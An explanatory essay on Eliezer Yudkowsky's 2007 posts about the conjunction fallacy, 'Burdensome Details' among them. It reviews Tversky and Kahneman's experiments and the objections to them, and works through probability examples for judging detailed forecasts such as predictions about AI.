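# Yudkowsky's "Burdensome Details" and the conjunction fallacy in AI risk arguments

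## The three posts and the probability rule behind them

The conjunction fallacy is the error of judging a detailed claim more probable than a plainer claim that it contains, such as rating "rain and high winds tomorrow" as likelier than "rain tomorrow". The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, reported many experiments in which most people made this error. In September 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote three posts about their work for Overcoming Bias, a blog on errors of human reasoning written mainly by him and the economist Robin Hanson. The third, *Burdensome Details* (2007), turned the finding into advice for people who read predictions. Every detail in a forecast is one more thing that has to come true, so every detail needs its own evidence.

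Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a Californian nonprofit that later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Forecasts in his field tend to be stories with many parts, in which somebody builds a machine smarter than people, by a particular method, and the machine then does particular things. Both people who fear AI and people who expect it to go well tell such stories, which is why the posts still come up in arguments about AI risk.

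Yudkowsky published all three posts within about two days. *Conjunction Fallacy* (2007) appeared on 19 September, "Conjunction Controversy (Or, How They Nail It Down)" at 02:41 UTC on 20 September, and "Burdensome Details" at 23:46 UTC the same day.

### The conjunction rule

A conjunction is a claim that two or more things are all true ("A and B"). A disjunction is a claim that at least one of several things is true ("A or B"). The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B given A), is the probability of B on the assumption that A is true. These are tied together by a simple product:

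P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The conjunction rule is that P(A and B) is never greater than either P(A) or P(B). The probability that A and B are both true is P(A) multiplied by the probability of B given A. That second probability is at most 1, so the product cannot be greater than P(A). The same argument with A and B swapped shows that it cannot be greater than P(B).

Yudkowsky explained the rule by counting people. Bill, a character from one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, is 34, intelligent but unimaginative and generally lifeless, and was good at mathematics in school but poor at the humanities. Imagine 100,000 people who fit that description. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 5,000 of them play jazz, 40,000 are accountants, and 1,000 are both. The probability that a person picked at random from this group plays jazz is 0.05. One jazz player in five is an accountant,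 so P(accountant given jazz) is 0.2, and the probability of being both is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. Starting from the accountants gives the same answer: 0.4 × 0.025 = 0.01. The accountants who play jazz cannot outnumber the jazz players, because every one of them is a jazz player.

Joining the descriptions with "or" instead gives a higher probability than either description alone. There are 44,000 people who are accountants or play jazz, with the 1,000 who do both counted once, so the probability is 0.44.

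The two sides of the rule can be equal. As a reader pointed out under *Conjunction Fallacy*, if every jazz player in the crowd happened to be an accountant, adding "and is an accountant" to "plays jazz" would not lower the probability. How much a detail lowers the probability depends on how strongly the rest of the claim already implies it, which P(B given A) measures.

Tversky and Kahneman stressed that the rule holds whether or not A and B are independent, and for any assignment of probabilities, because it requires only that one set of possibilities lie inside another. They were equally clear that, outside random sampling, probability theory does not determine the probability of an uncertain event. It only limits how the probabilities of different events can relate to one another. Somebody who gives 10% to the detailed story and 5% to the plain one has certainly made a mistake, but the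 rule doesn't show which number is wrong. Another early reader of the first post complained of this, and added that knowing about the bias had left him "still pretty helpless" to correct for it.

### Bill, the accountant who may play jazz

The Bill experiment appears in Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgments Of and By Representativeness* (1981), a technical report that was an early version of the book chapter Yudkowsky cites. Participants read the sketch of Bill and ranked eight statements about him from most to least probable. Five were filler (Bill is an architect, Bill climbs mountains for a hobby, and so on). The other three were the test:

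- Bill is an accountant.
- Bill plays jazz for a hobby.
- Bill is an accountant who plays jazz for a hobby.

Tversky and Kahneman wrote the sketch so that Bill would resemble an accountant but not a jazz player. They hypothesized that people judge probability by representativeness, which is how closely a claim resembles the description in front of them. Bill resembles an accountant who plays jazz more than he resembles someone known only to play jazz. If people rank the claims by resemblance, they should put the conjunction above "plays jazz", which violates the rule.

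Of 94 undergraduates with no background in statistics, 92% committed the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman had expected a little training to remove most of the errors, but it made almost no difference. Among 56 graduate and medical students who had taken some statistics, 86% made the same error. So did 83% of 32 graduate students in the decision science programme at Stanford's business school, who had all taken several advanced courses in probability and statistics. The error also persisted when Tversky and Kahneman replaced the long list of statements with only the two that matter. They asked a new group of 88 people which of the two was more probable, and 92% chose the accountant who plays jazz.

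Tversky and Kahneman then interviewed 36 of the graduate students and gave them the counting argument that every accountant who plays jazz is also a jazz player. More than two thirds said that they had ranked the conjunction higher, gave some resemblance as their reason, and agreed after some thought that they had been wrong. Only one claimed to have misread the question. Tversky and Kahneman admitted that the interview might have nudged people towards the rule. Even so, the responses suggest that people who break the conjunction rule on their own will accept it once someone shows it to them.

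Yudkowsky's retelling contains a few errors, none of which affects the result. He wrote that 92% of the undergraduates ranked the three descriptions in the order accountant, accountant who plays jazz, jazz player, but the published figure includes everyone who ranked the conjunction above jazz alone. He placed all the undergraduates at the University of British Columbia, though some were at Stanford. He also dated the experiment to 1974, the year of an earlier study in Jerusalem that used different character sketches.

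### What each post argues

"Conjunction Fallacy" is mostly exposition. Yudkowsky asks the reader to rank six statements about Bill (instead of eight), states the rule, and describes two further experiments, a bet on rolls of a die and a test of professional forecasters. He concludes that extra detail can make an event seem more plausible while making it less probable. He then asks whether the reader has a favourite futurist, and "How many details do they tack onto their amazing, futuristic predictions?"

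Several readers objected in the comments that the participants might not have been reasoning badly. A person who sees "Bill plays jazz" next to "Bill is an accountant who plays jazz" may take the first statement to mean that Bill plays jazz and is *not* an accountant, and on that reading there is no fallacy. Yudkowsky replies in "Conjunction Controversy". He asks readers to be as charitable to the scientists as they are to the participants, because if a blog reader can think of an alternative explanation in a minute, the researchers have probably thought of it too. He describes follow-up experiments that Tversky, Kahneman and others designed to rule out misreadings, and he relies most on the close match between how probable people find a statement and how well they think it fits the description. He also argues that a doctor or a gambler who substitutes resemblance for probability still gets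 the wrong answer in practice, whatever "probable" meant to them.

"Burdensome Details" starts from a harder problem. Someone who sees the plain claim and the detailed claim side by side can catch the error by checking which contains the other. In the forecaster experiment, nobody could do that because each forecaster saw only one statement. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. The other estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then break off relations, and this group gave higher probabilities. Yudkowsky asks what the forecasters could have done differently without a second statement to compare or any knowledge of what the experiment was about.

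Yudkowsky answers that they would have had to react to the word "and" by itself, and to feel each added detail as a burden on the prediction, though most people feel it as support. The post's title contrasts with its epigraph, a line from Gilbert and Sullivan's *The Mikado* about "corroborative detail" that lends conviction to an unconvincing story. Yudkowsky also describes talking to a man captivated by a futurist's theory that universes replicate through black holes, that advanced civilisations manufacture those black holes, and that universes evolved to make civilisations do this. Yudkowsky told him that universes were more likely to replicate for any reason at all than for this particular reason. The man replied, "Oh." Until then, he had taken evidence for one part of the theory as evidence for all of it.

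One of the post's first commenters offered a simpler account of the forecasters' mistake. If Russia invaded Poland, a diplomatic break would be quite likely, so P(break given invasion) is high. The forecasters may have reported something close to that number when asked for P(invasion and break), which also depends on the small chance of an invasion. On this account, the added detail misleads because it supplies a cause, and the reader forgets that the cause has to happen first.

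People reading a forecast usually see only the detailed scenario, without a simpler version to compare it with.

### The 2006 message about Ray Kurzweil

Yudkowsky had used the argument against AI forecasts sixteen months before the posts. On 3 May 2006, Bob Seidensticker asked him on the futurist mailing list SL4 what he thought of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose book *The Singularity Is Near* predicts that people will merge with their machines and become far more intelligent. Yudkowsky's reply, *Re: Anti-singularity spam* (2006), consisted mostly of a section on the conjunction fallacy from a chapter he had recently written for a book on global catastrophic risks, followed by passages he had cut from an earlier draft.

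Applying this rule, he wrote that somebody must be more likely to build an AI than to build one by copying the human brain. Smarter-than-human intelligence must likewise be more likely to appear in some form than to appear by Kurzweil's route, in which brain-computer interfaces and medical nanotechnology add to people's brains until the biological part is a small fraction of the whole. His largest criticism of the book was that it contained "far, far too many details to be true".

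In the same message, Yudkowsky conceded that this criticism was not a refutation. He would have to pick a particular detail and argue at length that it was wrong, since otherwise "you might as well say the same about a detailed physics textbook". A physics textbook makes thousands of claims, and most of them are true because evidence supports each one and many follow from the others. Yudkowsky rejected Kurzweil's scenario because he thought its specific mechanisms were improbable, and he told his readers that they had no reason to take his word for it. The conjunction rule guarantees that the vaguer forecast is safer, but how much safer depends on the conditional probability of the details, which the two men disagreed about.

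Yudkowsky also applied the rule to his own argument. He suspected that Kurzweil had made the error because he did not know the psychological literature, but dropped this explanation from his thesis after noticing that it was an extra detail that could be wrong. He wrote that he had learned of this research only in 2003 and had then "had to throw out all my futurism from previous years and start over".

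Much of the material in the 2007 posts already appears here. Yudkowsky had cut the die bet from the chapter but restored it by his draft of that August, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006), and it reappears in two of the posts. In "Burdensome Details" he returns to an example about nanotechnological war with China and asks how anyone could know that it would be China. The quarrel behind "Conjunction Controversy" also dates from this exchange. About two hours after the message on Kurzweil, Richard Loosemore (2006) objected in *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*, partly because he thought ordinary people hear the plain statement as excluding the added detail. Yudkowsky replied that experimenters had disproved this "a dozen ways from Tuesday". In a further message that August, *Re: The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy* (2006), which reproduces that reply, he again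 told Loosemore to read the literature.

Tversky and Kahneman had also expressed the suspicion of futurists before Yudkowsky did. They ended their 1981 report by warning that politicians, "futurologists" and laypeople all look for the image of the future that best fits their picture of the present, and so build coherent, detailed scenarios. The added detail makes these scenarios seem more likely while making them less likely. They called reliance on representativeness "a primary reason for the unwarranted appeal of detailed scenarios". Yudkowsky's contribution was to apply the warning to AI and ask what a reader should do about it.

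### From the blog to the book

The three posts later moved, with their comments, to LessWrong, the community site Yudkowsky helped found in 2009. They are part of "the Sequences", the readers' name for the several hundred essays he wrote from 2006 to 2009. In March 2015 MIRI published a selection as an ebook. MIRI's release notice, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* (2015), puts the number of posts at around 340, while LessWrong's entry on *Rationality* lists 333 essays from the Sequences in six books.

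Of the three posts, the book includes only "Burdensome Details". It is the sixth of ten essays in "Predictably Wrong", the opening sequence of the first book, *Map and Territory*, and falls between "Availability" and "Planning Fallacy". An earlier *Announcement* of the ebook described the content as mostly unchanged apart from its order. Commenters had noticed that the post gave its six-sided die only five faces, four green and one red, and the book's text of *Burdensome Details* includes the missing red face.

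Because the book omits the other two posts, its readers get the advice and a single sentence saying that a long series of clever experiments "nailed down the standard interpretation", but not the post in which Yudkowsky described those experiments and answered the doubters. The advice has still spread without those posts. In *Rifts in Rationality*, published in the New Rambler Review, a reviewer of the book picked out the burdensome detail and likened the forecasters' error to predicting that a couple is more likely to have a son than a child.

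## Do the experiments show that added detail misleads people?

The most disputed test of the conjunction fallacy concerns an imaginary woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared about discrimination as a student and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman wrote the sketch to fit an active feminist and not a bank teller, then asked 88 undergraduates to order eight statements about her by probability. Of these students, 89% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller".

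This is a mistake only if the students understood the question as the experimenters did. Loosemore thought they had probably taken the shorter statement to mean that Linda is *not* an active feminist. He wrote that anyone who wanted the strict comparison would add that she might or might not be a feminist.

On Loosemore's reading, the popular answer could well be right. If 80% of the bank tellers who fit Linda's description are active feminists (an invented figure), she is four times as likely to be a feminist teller as a non-feminist one. Yudkowsky argued in "Conjunction Controversy" that people would be wrong even on this reading, because most bank tellers are not active feminists. (*Debating the conjunction fallacy* (Collins, 2019) reprints this passage and most of the post.) This argument is weak, because what matters is how many of the tellers *who resemble Linda* are feminists. The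 experiments are a much better reply to Loosemore.

### Tests of the "not a feminist" reading

Tversky and Kahneman had thought of this objection too. They asked 119 people to rate the likelihood of each statement separately on a nine-point scale, which gave nobody a reason to treat the two as alternatives, and 82% still rated the feminist bank teller higher. Then they reworded the plain statement to say that Linda might or might not also be a feminist, which is nearly the wording Loosemore asked for 23 years later. The error rate fell to 57% of 75 people, so misreading may explain some of the original result, but only 16% put the two statements in the right order.

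In a between-subjects test, each group sees only one of the statements being compared, so the contrast between them can't lead anyone to read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". In one such test of 86 undergraduates, one group ranked the statement that Linda is a feminist bank teller against five unrelated statements about her, and the other ranked the statement that she is a bank teller against the same five. The feminist bank teller had a mean rank of 3.3 and the plain one 4.4, where lower means more probable.

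Doctors judging patients showed the same pattern. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 internists five problems, one of which described a 55-year-old woman with a blood clot in the lung ten days after a gallbladder operation. The doctors ranked six possibilities by likelihood, including partial paralysis, which is very unusual in such a patient, and partial paralysis together with shortness of breath, which is typical. When both the unusual symptom and the pair appeared on the same list, an average of 91% ranked the pair higher, with a range of 73% to 100% across the five problems.

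The instructions reminded the doctors that a patient could have several of the symptoms. When asked afterwards how they had read the question, 60 of the 62 who answered said they had taken each symptom to be among those the patient had, not the only one. Another 24 doctors discussed their own errors on the questionnaire in a group, and most seemed surprised and dismayed. It's hard to see how Loosemore's reading could be right given this evidence.

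### What people mean by "probable"

A subtler objection concerns the word "probable". Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, pointed out that dictionaries also connect it with plausibility or a credible story, and argued that people have good reason to choose one of those meanings here. Listeners normally assume that a speaker tells them things for a purpose. If "probable" has its mathematical meaning, the sketch of Linda has no purpose, because the conjunction rule gives the answer whatever she is like. So people look for a meaning that makes the sketch useful.

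Hertwig and Gigerenzer tested how people understood the Linda problem by giving it to 18 students in Munich. Fifteen broke the conjunction rule. The students then had to explain what "probability" meant in the problem to an imagined person whose German was too limited to know the word. Only seven of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 students who broke the rule gave no mathematical paraphrase.

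This is decent evidence that people don't hear "probable" as a technical term. But the sample was small, the students had already given their rankings, and people tend to use everyday synonyms when they explain a word to a foreigner.

The evidence that Yudkowsky called "the ultimate proof" doesn't settle the matter either. One group ranked the statements by how well they fit Linda, and another ranked them by how probable they were. Kahneman (2018), in the online text of his 2002 Nobel lecture, puts the correlation between the two sets of mean rankings at 0.99. In the first group, 85% said that Linda resembled a feminist bank teller more than a bank teller. In the second, 89% said that she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller. This is excellent evidence that people judged by resemblance, but people who thought that "probable" *meant* something like "fits the description" would produce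 the same correlation. Kahneman found it unlikely that educated people's concept of probability is exactly the same as similarity. He thought they understood the question and then answered an easier one without noticing.

Asking people to bet avoids the word "probable", since whoever picks the less probable option will lose more often however they interpret the word. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 60 students which statement about Linda they would bet on if they could win $10, 56% chose the feminist bank teller. Yudkowsky cited this as a bet with a payoff, though the question was hypothetical. The error was also much less common than when 142 students were asked which of the same two statements was more probable, and 85% chose wrongly. Tversky and Kahneman guessed that thinking about a bet leads some people to notice that a bet on "bank teller" can win when a bet on "feminist bank teller"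 loses.

Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin found in *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* (2010) that modest payments for a correct answer reduced errors on the Linda problem, and that letting people consult one another in groups of two or three reduced them much more. They doubted that the fallacy matters much for real economic decisions. However, their participants could see both statements, and a group can reach the conjunction rule through discussion only if someone notices that it applies.

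### The die with four green faces

Tversky and Kahneman's other betting experiment used a die with four green faces and two red ones. Students chose one of three sequences, RGRRR, GRGRRR or GRRRRR, where G is green and R is red. The experimenters would then roll the die 20 times, and a student would win $25 if their sequence turned up on successive rolls. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose GRGRRR.

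The second sequence is just the first with an extra G in front. Whenever GRGRRR appears, RGRRR has appeared as well, so a bet on the shorter sequence wins every time the longer one would and sometimes when it wouldn't. Each roll is green with probability 2/3 and red with probability 1/3, so the chance of getting each sequence from a given starting roll is:

- RGRRR: 2/3 × (1/3)⁴ = 2/243, or about 0.82%
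- GRGRRR: (2/3)² × (1/3)⁴ = 4/729, or about 0.55%

In 20 rolls, RGRRR can start at 16 places and GRGRRR at 15. Multiplying these counts by the chance of the sequence at any one place gives 13.2% for RGRRR and 8.2% for GRGRRR. Both figures are slightly too high, because they count a game twice if the sequence turns up twice. Two copies of GRGRRR can't overlap, and there are 45 ways to fit two into 20 rolls and 10 ways to fit three. If q = 4/729 is the chance of GRGRRR at any one place, the exact chance of winning is 15q − 45q² + 10q³, or 8.1%. Copies of RGRRR can share an R, so the sum is longer, but it comes to 12.5%. At $25 a win, the bet on RGRRR was worth about $3.12 and the more popular bet on GRGRRR about $2.02.

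The students seem to have chosen the sequence that looked most like the die, which is mostly green. GRGRRR has the largest share of greens. In a further test, Tversky and Kahneman put the extra G at the end, which makes it easier to see that the longer sequence starts with the same five rolls as the shorter one. Even then, 63% of 59 people preferred the longer sequence.

Loosemore tried the die problem during his argument with Yudkowsky and chose GRGRRR. He explained that he had been in a hurry and had noticed the different proportions of colours but missed that one string was shorter. Yudkowsky replied, correctly, that this was the standard result with the standard explanation. The die problem is the best answer to the complaint about "probable", since its instructions never use the word.

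The mistake about the sequences is easy to correct, though. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 88 students an argument for each sequence, 76% picked the correct argument. But in the Linda problem, 65% of 58 students preferred the wrong argument.

### The forecasters and the "factor of four"

The test closest to Yudkowsky's subject took place in Istanbul in July 1982, at the Second International Congress on Forecasting. The 115 participants were mostly professional analysts, and they gave a diplomatic break a higher probability when the question added a Russian invasion of Poland. Tversky and Kahneman also tried a pair of statements about oil on the forecasters, and one about a flood on students:

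| Event in 1983 | Added cause | Estimate without the cause | Estimate with the cause | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Russia invades Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% | 3.4 |
| US oil consumption falls 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% | 1.6 |
| Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% | 1.4 |

The estimates are geometric means, so a few very high answers don't dominate the average. In "Burdensome Details" Yudkowsky wrote that the forecasters should have penalised the detailed prediction by "a factor of four, at least, according to the experimental details". The actual ratio is 3.4, the largest of the three.

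The correction could reasonably be larger than 3.4. Dividing the higher estimate by 3.4 only makes the two estimates equal, which would mean that relations could not break down without an invasion of Poland. If forecasters thought that half of all breakdowns would come with an invasion, they would need to divide by 6.7. Tversky and Kahneman made the same point about a different experiment. So "at least" is defensible, but the figure of four isn't in the data, and the other two examples would have given Yudkowsky a much smaller minimum.

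The calculation also assumes that the *lower* estimate was right. Loosemore questioned this for the flood question. He suggested that students asked only about a flood may never have thought of an earthquake, and so judged the chance of an ordinary flood killing that many people. If so, their estimate was too low, and the added detail reminded the other students of a real danger. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation of the oil result fits this. They suspected that the effect was smaller there because a big drop in consumption brings higher prices to mind anyway.

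The two groups' answers are still inconsistent, but this doesn't show that the estimate for the detailed scenario was the bad one. When a scenario mentions a cause the reader had overlooked, the reader may be right to raise their probability for the plain outcome.

A reader of "Burdensome Details" suggested that the forecasters had reported the probability of a break *given* an invasion. Tversky and Kahneman had already tested this idea on a different problem. They asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one. Of the students, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. Those who made this error estimated the second group at 45% on average, whereas people asked directly what percentage of the over-55s had had a heart attack said 59%, so the students weren't just answering the conditional question.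 Tversky and Kahneman thought that the conditional probability comes to mind first and pulls the other estimate towards it.

### Counting people instead of judging probabilities

Small changes to the heart-attack question had large effects. The error rate dropped from 65% to 25% when Tversky and Kahneman asked how many *of 100 men* fell into each group, and to 11% when they also had people first estimate the number of men over 55. A commenter on *Conjunction Fallacy* cited a 1994 chapter by Gigerenzer in which only 13% erred after he reworded the problem in terms of frequencies.

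Hertwig and Gigerenzer took this as support for their view, because "how many" has fewer meanings than "how probable". Tversky and Kahneman thought that counting people makes it easier to see that one group lies inside the other. The results of the original heart-attack question support Tversky and Kahneman's explanation. Participants had to give percentages, which Hertwig and Gigerenzer themselves classed as a mathematical meaning of probability, and most still answered incorrectly.

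Asking for counts doesn't prevent the error when each person sees only one question. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and another group how many seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. Every word that fits the first description also fits the second, yet the median guess was 13.4 in the first group and 4.7 in the second.

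Hertwig and Kahneman later tested their disagreement jointly, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001). Frequency wording did not reliably remove the effect, and the two men still disagreed about why. Kahneman cites this work in his lecture when he says that the predicted pattern has no documented exceptions in between-subjects tests, or when the two critical statements appear in a longer list. He also concedes that the errors are less robust when people compare the statements directly.

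His lecture adds a case that misunderstanding the word "probable" can't explain, because it involves no probabilities. Christopher Hsee asked people to price sets of dinnerware. One set had 24 good pieces, and another had the same 24 plus 16 more, nine of them broken. People who saw only one set offered $33 for the smaller and $23 for the larger, but people who saw both would pay more for the larger. Those who saw only one set seem to have judged the average quality of its pieces, much as people judge how well a whole description fits Linda.

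### Was it "nailed down"?

Yudkowsky wrote that the conventional interpretation "has been nearly absolutely nailed down". That was a fair description of the evidence that the error exists. Students, doctors and professional forecasters all made it, and no single misreading of the questions explains all the results from the doctors, the die experiment and the experiments that used separate groups.

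It was too strong as a claim about the explanation, because Tversky and Kahneman did not attribute everything to representativeness. They explained the Poland result by the causal link between an invasion and a diplomatic break, and the "ing" result by how easily examples come to mind. In their earlier report, they had already given up the view that people judge probability by resemblance alone. Yudkowsky's post also left out some of the results that most favour the critics, including the effect of counting people. It did not mention that only 36% of 64 graduate students with statistical training made the error when they rated the two Linda statements side by side.

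Tversky and Kahneman tested forecasts that joined only two events, so applying their results to a long scenario requires a further inference. They also chose the problems to produce errors, and warned that the results don't show how common such errors are elsewhere. Many added details don't mislead people. When the sketch of Linda said only that she was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the conjunction rule. People also judged it unlikely that Bill is bored by music and plays jazz, because the two conflict.

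In another version of the heart-attack problem, 58% of people thought it more probable that a man had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. Only 29% made the error when the man over 55 was someone unrelated. A detail misleads most when it fits the rest of the description or supplies a cause for the event.

Unfortunately, a good scenario writer includes those details. Tversky and Kahneman also cite earlier experiments in which people overestimated conjunctions without breaking the conjunction rule. They rated "A and B" as less probable than B, but more probable than their own estimates of the parts implied. This error could grow over a chain of ten events, though none of these results shows how fast.

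A longer description may also make an event seem less likely. Earlier research had found that spelling out the particular cases an event includes makes it seem more likely. In six studies, Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, found that this often had the opposite effect, especially when people could easily have thought of the cases themselves. The longer description was harder to take in, and people treated the difficulty as a sign that the event was improbable. Spelling out cases is not the same as adding conditions, but a long forecast usually does both, so it could make readers either too credulous or too dismissive.

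## How to judge a prediction with many details

In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky explains how to read a forecast that comes without a simpler version to compare it with. He doesn't number his advice, but it comes to five steps:

1. Notice each "and", along with words that do the same job, such as "because" and "followed by".
2. Separate the details so that each one is a claim of its own.
3. Ask of each claim, "How do we know this detail?"
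4. Compare the whole story with the same outcome happening for any reason.
5. Add up how improbable the details are, instead of averaging them.

The first three steps apply even to details that seem incidental. In Yudkowsky's story about nanotechnological war, naming China is a prediction about which country will break an arms control agreement, so the storyteller needs a reason for choosing China over other countries.

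The fourth step is harder than it sounds, because a bare outcome brings few causes to mind. "The United States and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations" can sound like a claim that they do so for *no* reason, when it covers every possible reason. People make a similar mistake with prices. In his 2006 message about Kurzweil, Yudkowsky cited a 1993 study by Eric Johnson and colleagues, who asked three groups of business students due to travel to Bangkok what they would pay for terrorism insurance. The groups offered less for policies that covered more, with averages of $17.19 for the flight home, $13.90 for the flights in both directions, and $7.44 for the entire trip.

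### Evidence for one part of a story

The black-hole theory in Yudkowsky's anecdote contains at least four claims: universes replicate, they do so through black holes, advanced civilisations manufacture those black holes, and universes evolved to make civilisations do this.

Strong evidence for the first claim can still leave the whole theory improbable. As an example with invented numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance that universes replicate at all, and that if they do, the other three claims have a 1% chance of all being true. The whole theory then has a probability of 0.1%. If strong new evidence raises the chance of replication to 90% but has no bearing on how universes replicate, the theory's probability rises to 0.9%.

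Yudkowsky wrote that support for replication "is not support for the package". This is slightly too strong, since the theory has become nine times as probable. But even proof that universes replicate could only raise its probability to 1%. Raising it further would require evidence about black holes and civilisations.

Yudkowsky gave a cruder example in a later post, *Decoherence is Falsifiable and Testable*. In it, somebody proposes that tiny angels push charged particles around, and that the electromagnetic field only tells the angels what to do. This theory makes all the successful predictions of ordinary electromagnetism. Those predictions are no reason to believe in the angels, because physicists would get the same results if the angels didn't exist.

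### Adding absurdity in bits

The fifth step comes from an experiment about Ronald Reagan. In 1981, 68% of participants thought it more likely that Reagan would both support unwed mothers and cut federal support to local governments than that he would support unwed mothers. Yudkowsky attributes this to people averaging the two claims, so that the plausible one makes up for the implausible one. In his 2006 message, he quotes the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff on lawyers who exploit this habit by hiding the weakest link of an argument near the beginning of a closing speech and finishing with points nobody could dispute.

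Yudkowsky's alternative is to measure a claim's improbability, which he calls its absurdity, in bits. The absurdity of a claim with probability P is −log₂ P, so each extra bit halves the probability. A claim with a 50% chance has an absurdity of 1 bit, a claim with a 1 in 16 chance has 4 bits, and a certain claim has 0 bits. Multiplying probabilities corresponds to adding their bits.

Yudkowsky gives the cut to local governments 1 bit, since it might or might not happen, and the support for unwed mothers 4 bits. The total is 5 bits, or 1 chance in 32. Someone who averaged the two figures would get 2.5 bits, or about 18%. That is nearly three times the probability of the support for unwed mothers alone, so averaging produces the conjunction fallacy.

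The sum is only right if the second figure is conditional on the first:

absurdity(A and B) = absurdity(A) + absurdity(B given A)

Yudkowsky doesn't mention this condition, which can change the answer a lot. A commenter under *Burdensome Details* suggested that Reagan might support unwed mothers as part of a deal that got him his spending cuts. If he would do it only in such a deal, the support still has an absurdity of 4 bits, but the cuts come with it and add nothing, so the total is 4 bits, or 1 in 16. (Starting from the cuts gives the same total, because the support then adds only 3 bits to their 1.) As another commenter replied, this makes the statement with both details as probable as the one with the support alone, and nothing could make it more probable.

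Suppose instead that any money for unwed mothers would have to go through local governments, so Reagan would make the cuts in only 1 in 16 of the cases where he supports the mothers. The cuts then add 4 bits, for a total of 8, or 1 in 256. The same detail adds nothing in one case and 4 bits in the other, so a reader can't tell how much it adds by looking at the detail alone.

### The invasion of Poland with numbers

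The forecasters' question about Poland makes a good worked example. The following figures are invented. Suppose that Russia has a 1% chance of invading Poland this year, that an invasion would lead to a diplomatic break with a probability of 40%, and that without an invasion the chance of a break is 0.3%. Then:

- Invasion and break: 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.0040, or 0.4%
- Break without an invasion: 0.99 × 0.003 = 0.00297, or about 0.3%
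- Break for any reason: 0.0040 + 0.00297 = 0.00697, or about 0.7%

The invasion has an improbability of 6.6 bits, and the break that follows it adds another 1.3, so the detailed story comes to 8.0 bits after rounding. A break for any reason comes to 7.2 bits. Specifying that the break will come through an invasion therefore adds 0.8 bits, which divides the probability by about 1.7. The reduction is small because, on these figures, 57% of all breaks would follow an invasion.

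A forecaster who gets the detailed story wrong may need a much larger correction than Yudkowsky's "factor of four, at least". Someone who reports the 40%, forgetting that Russia has to invade first, is too high by a factor of 100. Someone who averages the two parts' probabilities in bits will say about 6%, which is too high by a factor of 16. But someone who has already calculated the probability correctly needs no correction, so it's better to estimate the parts than to apply a standard discount to the whole.

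### When the detail reveals a missing cause

The best objection to the post came from another commenter, Nick Tarleton, and resembles Loosemore's about the flood question. Tarleton supposed that an invasion of Poland was the only likely cause of a diplomatic break, and that nobody would think of it without a prompt. The forecasters who read about the invasion could then reasonably give a higher probability than those who didn't. Tarleton still blamed the forecasters for "a massive failure of imagination".

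In the worked example, a forecaster who never thinks of an invasion might put the chance of a break at 0.3%, while a colleague who reads the detailed story multiplies 1% by 40% and answers 0.4%. Together, their answers break the conjunction rule, but the colleague has made no mistake. The first forecaster should add the missing 0.4% to get 0.7%.

Years later, a commenter called Hastings made a purer version of the objection using arithmetic. He claimed that a certain 180-digit number had a factor beginning with the digit 2, then gave the factor. Finding a factor of such a number would take years of computing time, but anyone can check the division in seconds. A reader, it seems, should therefore be more confident of the detailed claim than of the plain one. Richard Kennaway answered that the division is new evidence, and once a reader has done it, the plain claim is just as certain as the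 detailed one.

Forecasts work the same way. If a detail reveals a real cause, the reader should raise the estimate for the plain outcome to at least the estimate for the story. The third step helps to tell a real cause from a vivid one. If the reader considers the two numbers separately and still believes 1% for the invasion and 40% for its consequence, the reader had missed a real cause. Someone who has missed one important cause has probably missed others, which is another reason to raise the plain estimate. If the only reason to expect the invasion is how well it would explain the break, the plain estimate should stay where it was.

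### Ways to misuse the advice

Many added details do little to lower a prediction's probability, and the easiest mistake is to mark down every conjunction by reflex. The wiki summary in a LessWrong rerun of the post told readers to feel every added detail pushing a claim's probability "down towards zero". In *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a photon that has travelled too far into space for anyone to detect it again. Its continued existence follows from laws of physics that people already accept, so believing in it requires no extra assumption, whereas believing that the photon had vanished would require a new law.

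The conjunction rule also can't rank rival stories when neither contains the other. For example, it can't establish whether "invasion and break" is more likely than "the Soviet leader dies this year". The second is shorter, but a reader still has to estimate both probabilities. Yudkowsky makes this point in *Decoherence is Simple* and adds that a story with ten yes-or-no details competes with 1,023 equally detailed others. If the original story is improbable, most of the others probably are too, so its improbability is not an argument for any one of them.

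A different error is to treat a witness like a forecaster. One reader of "Burdensome Details" suggested that people may find detail convincing because they learned to judge whether other people were lying. A liar has to invent a time and place that an honest witness only has to remember. Suppose that half of all witnesses are honest, that 60% of the honest ones and 30% of the liars give specifics, and that the event happened only if the witness is honest. The event then has a probability of 36% after a vague report and 67% after a specific one. If honest witnesses get all their specifics right nine times in ten, the event with all its details has a probability of 60%, still well above the 36% for the bare event after a vague report. This doesn't violate the conjunction rule, because the two figures depend on different evidence.

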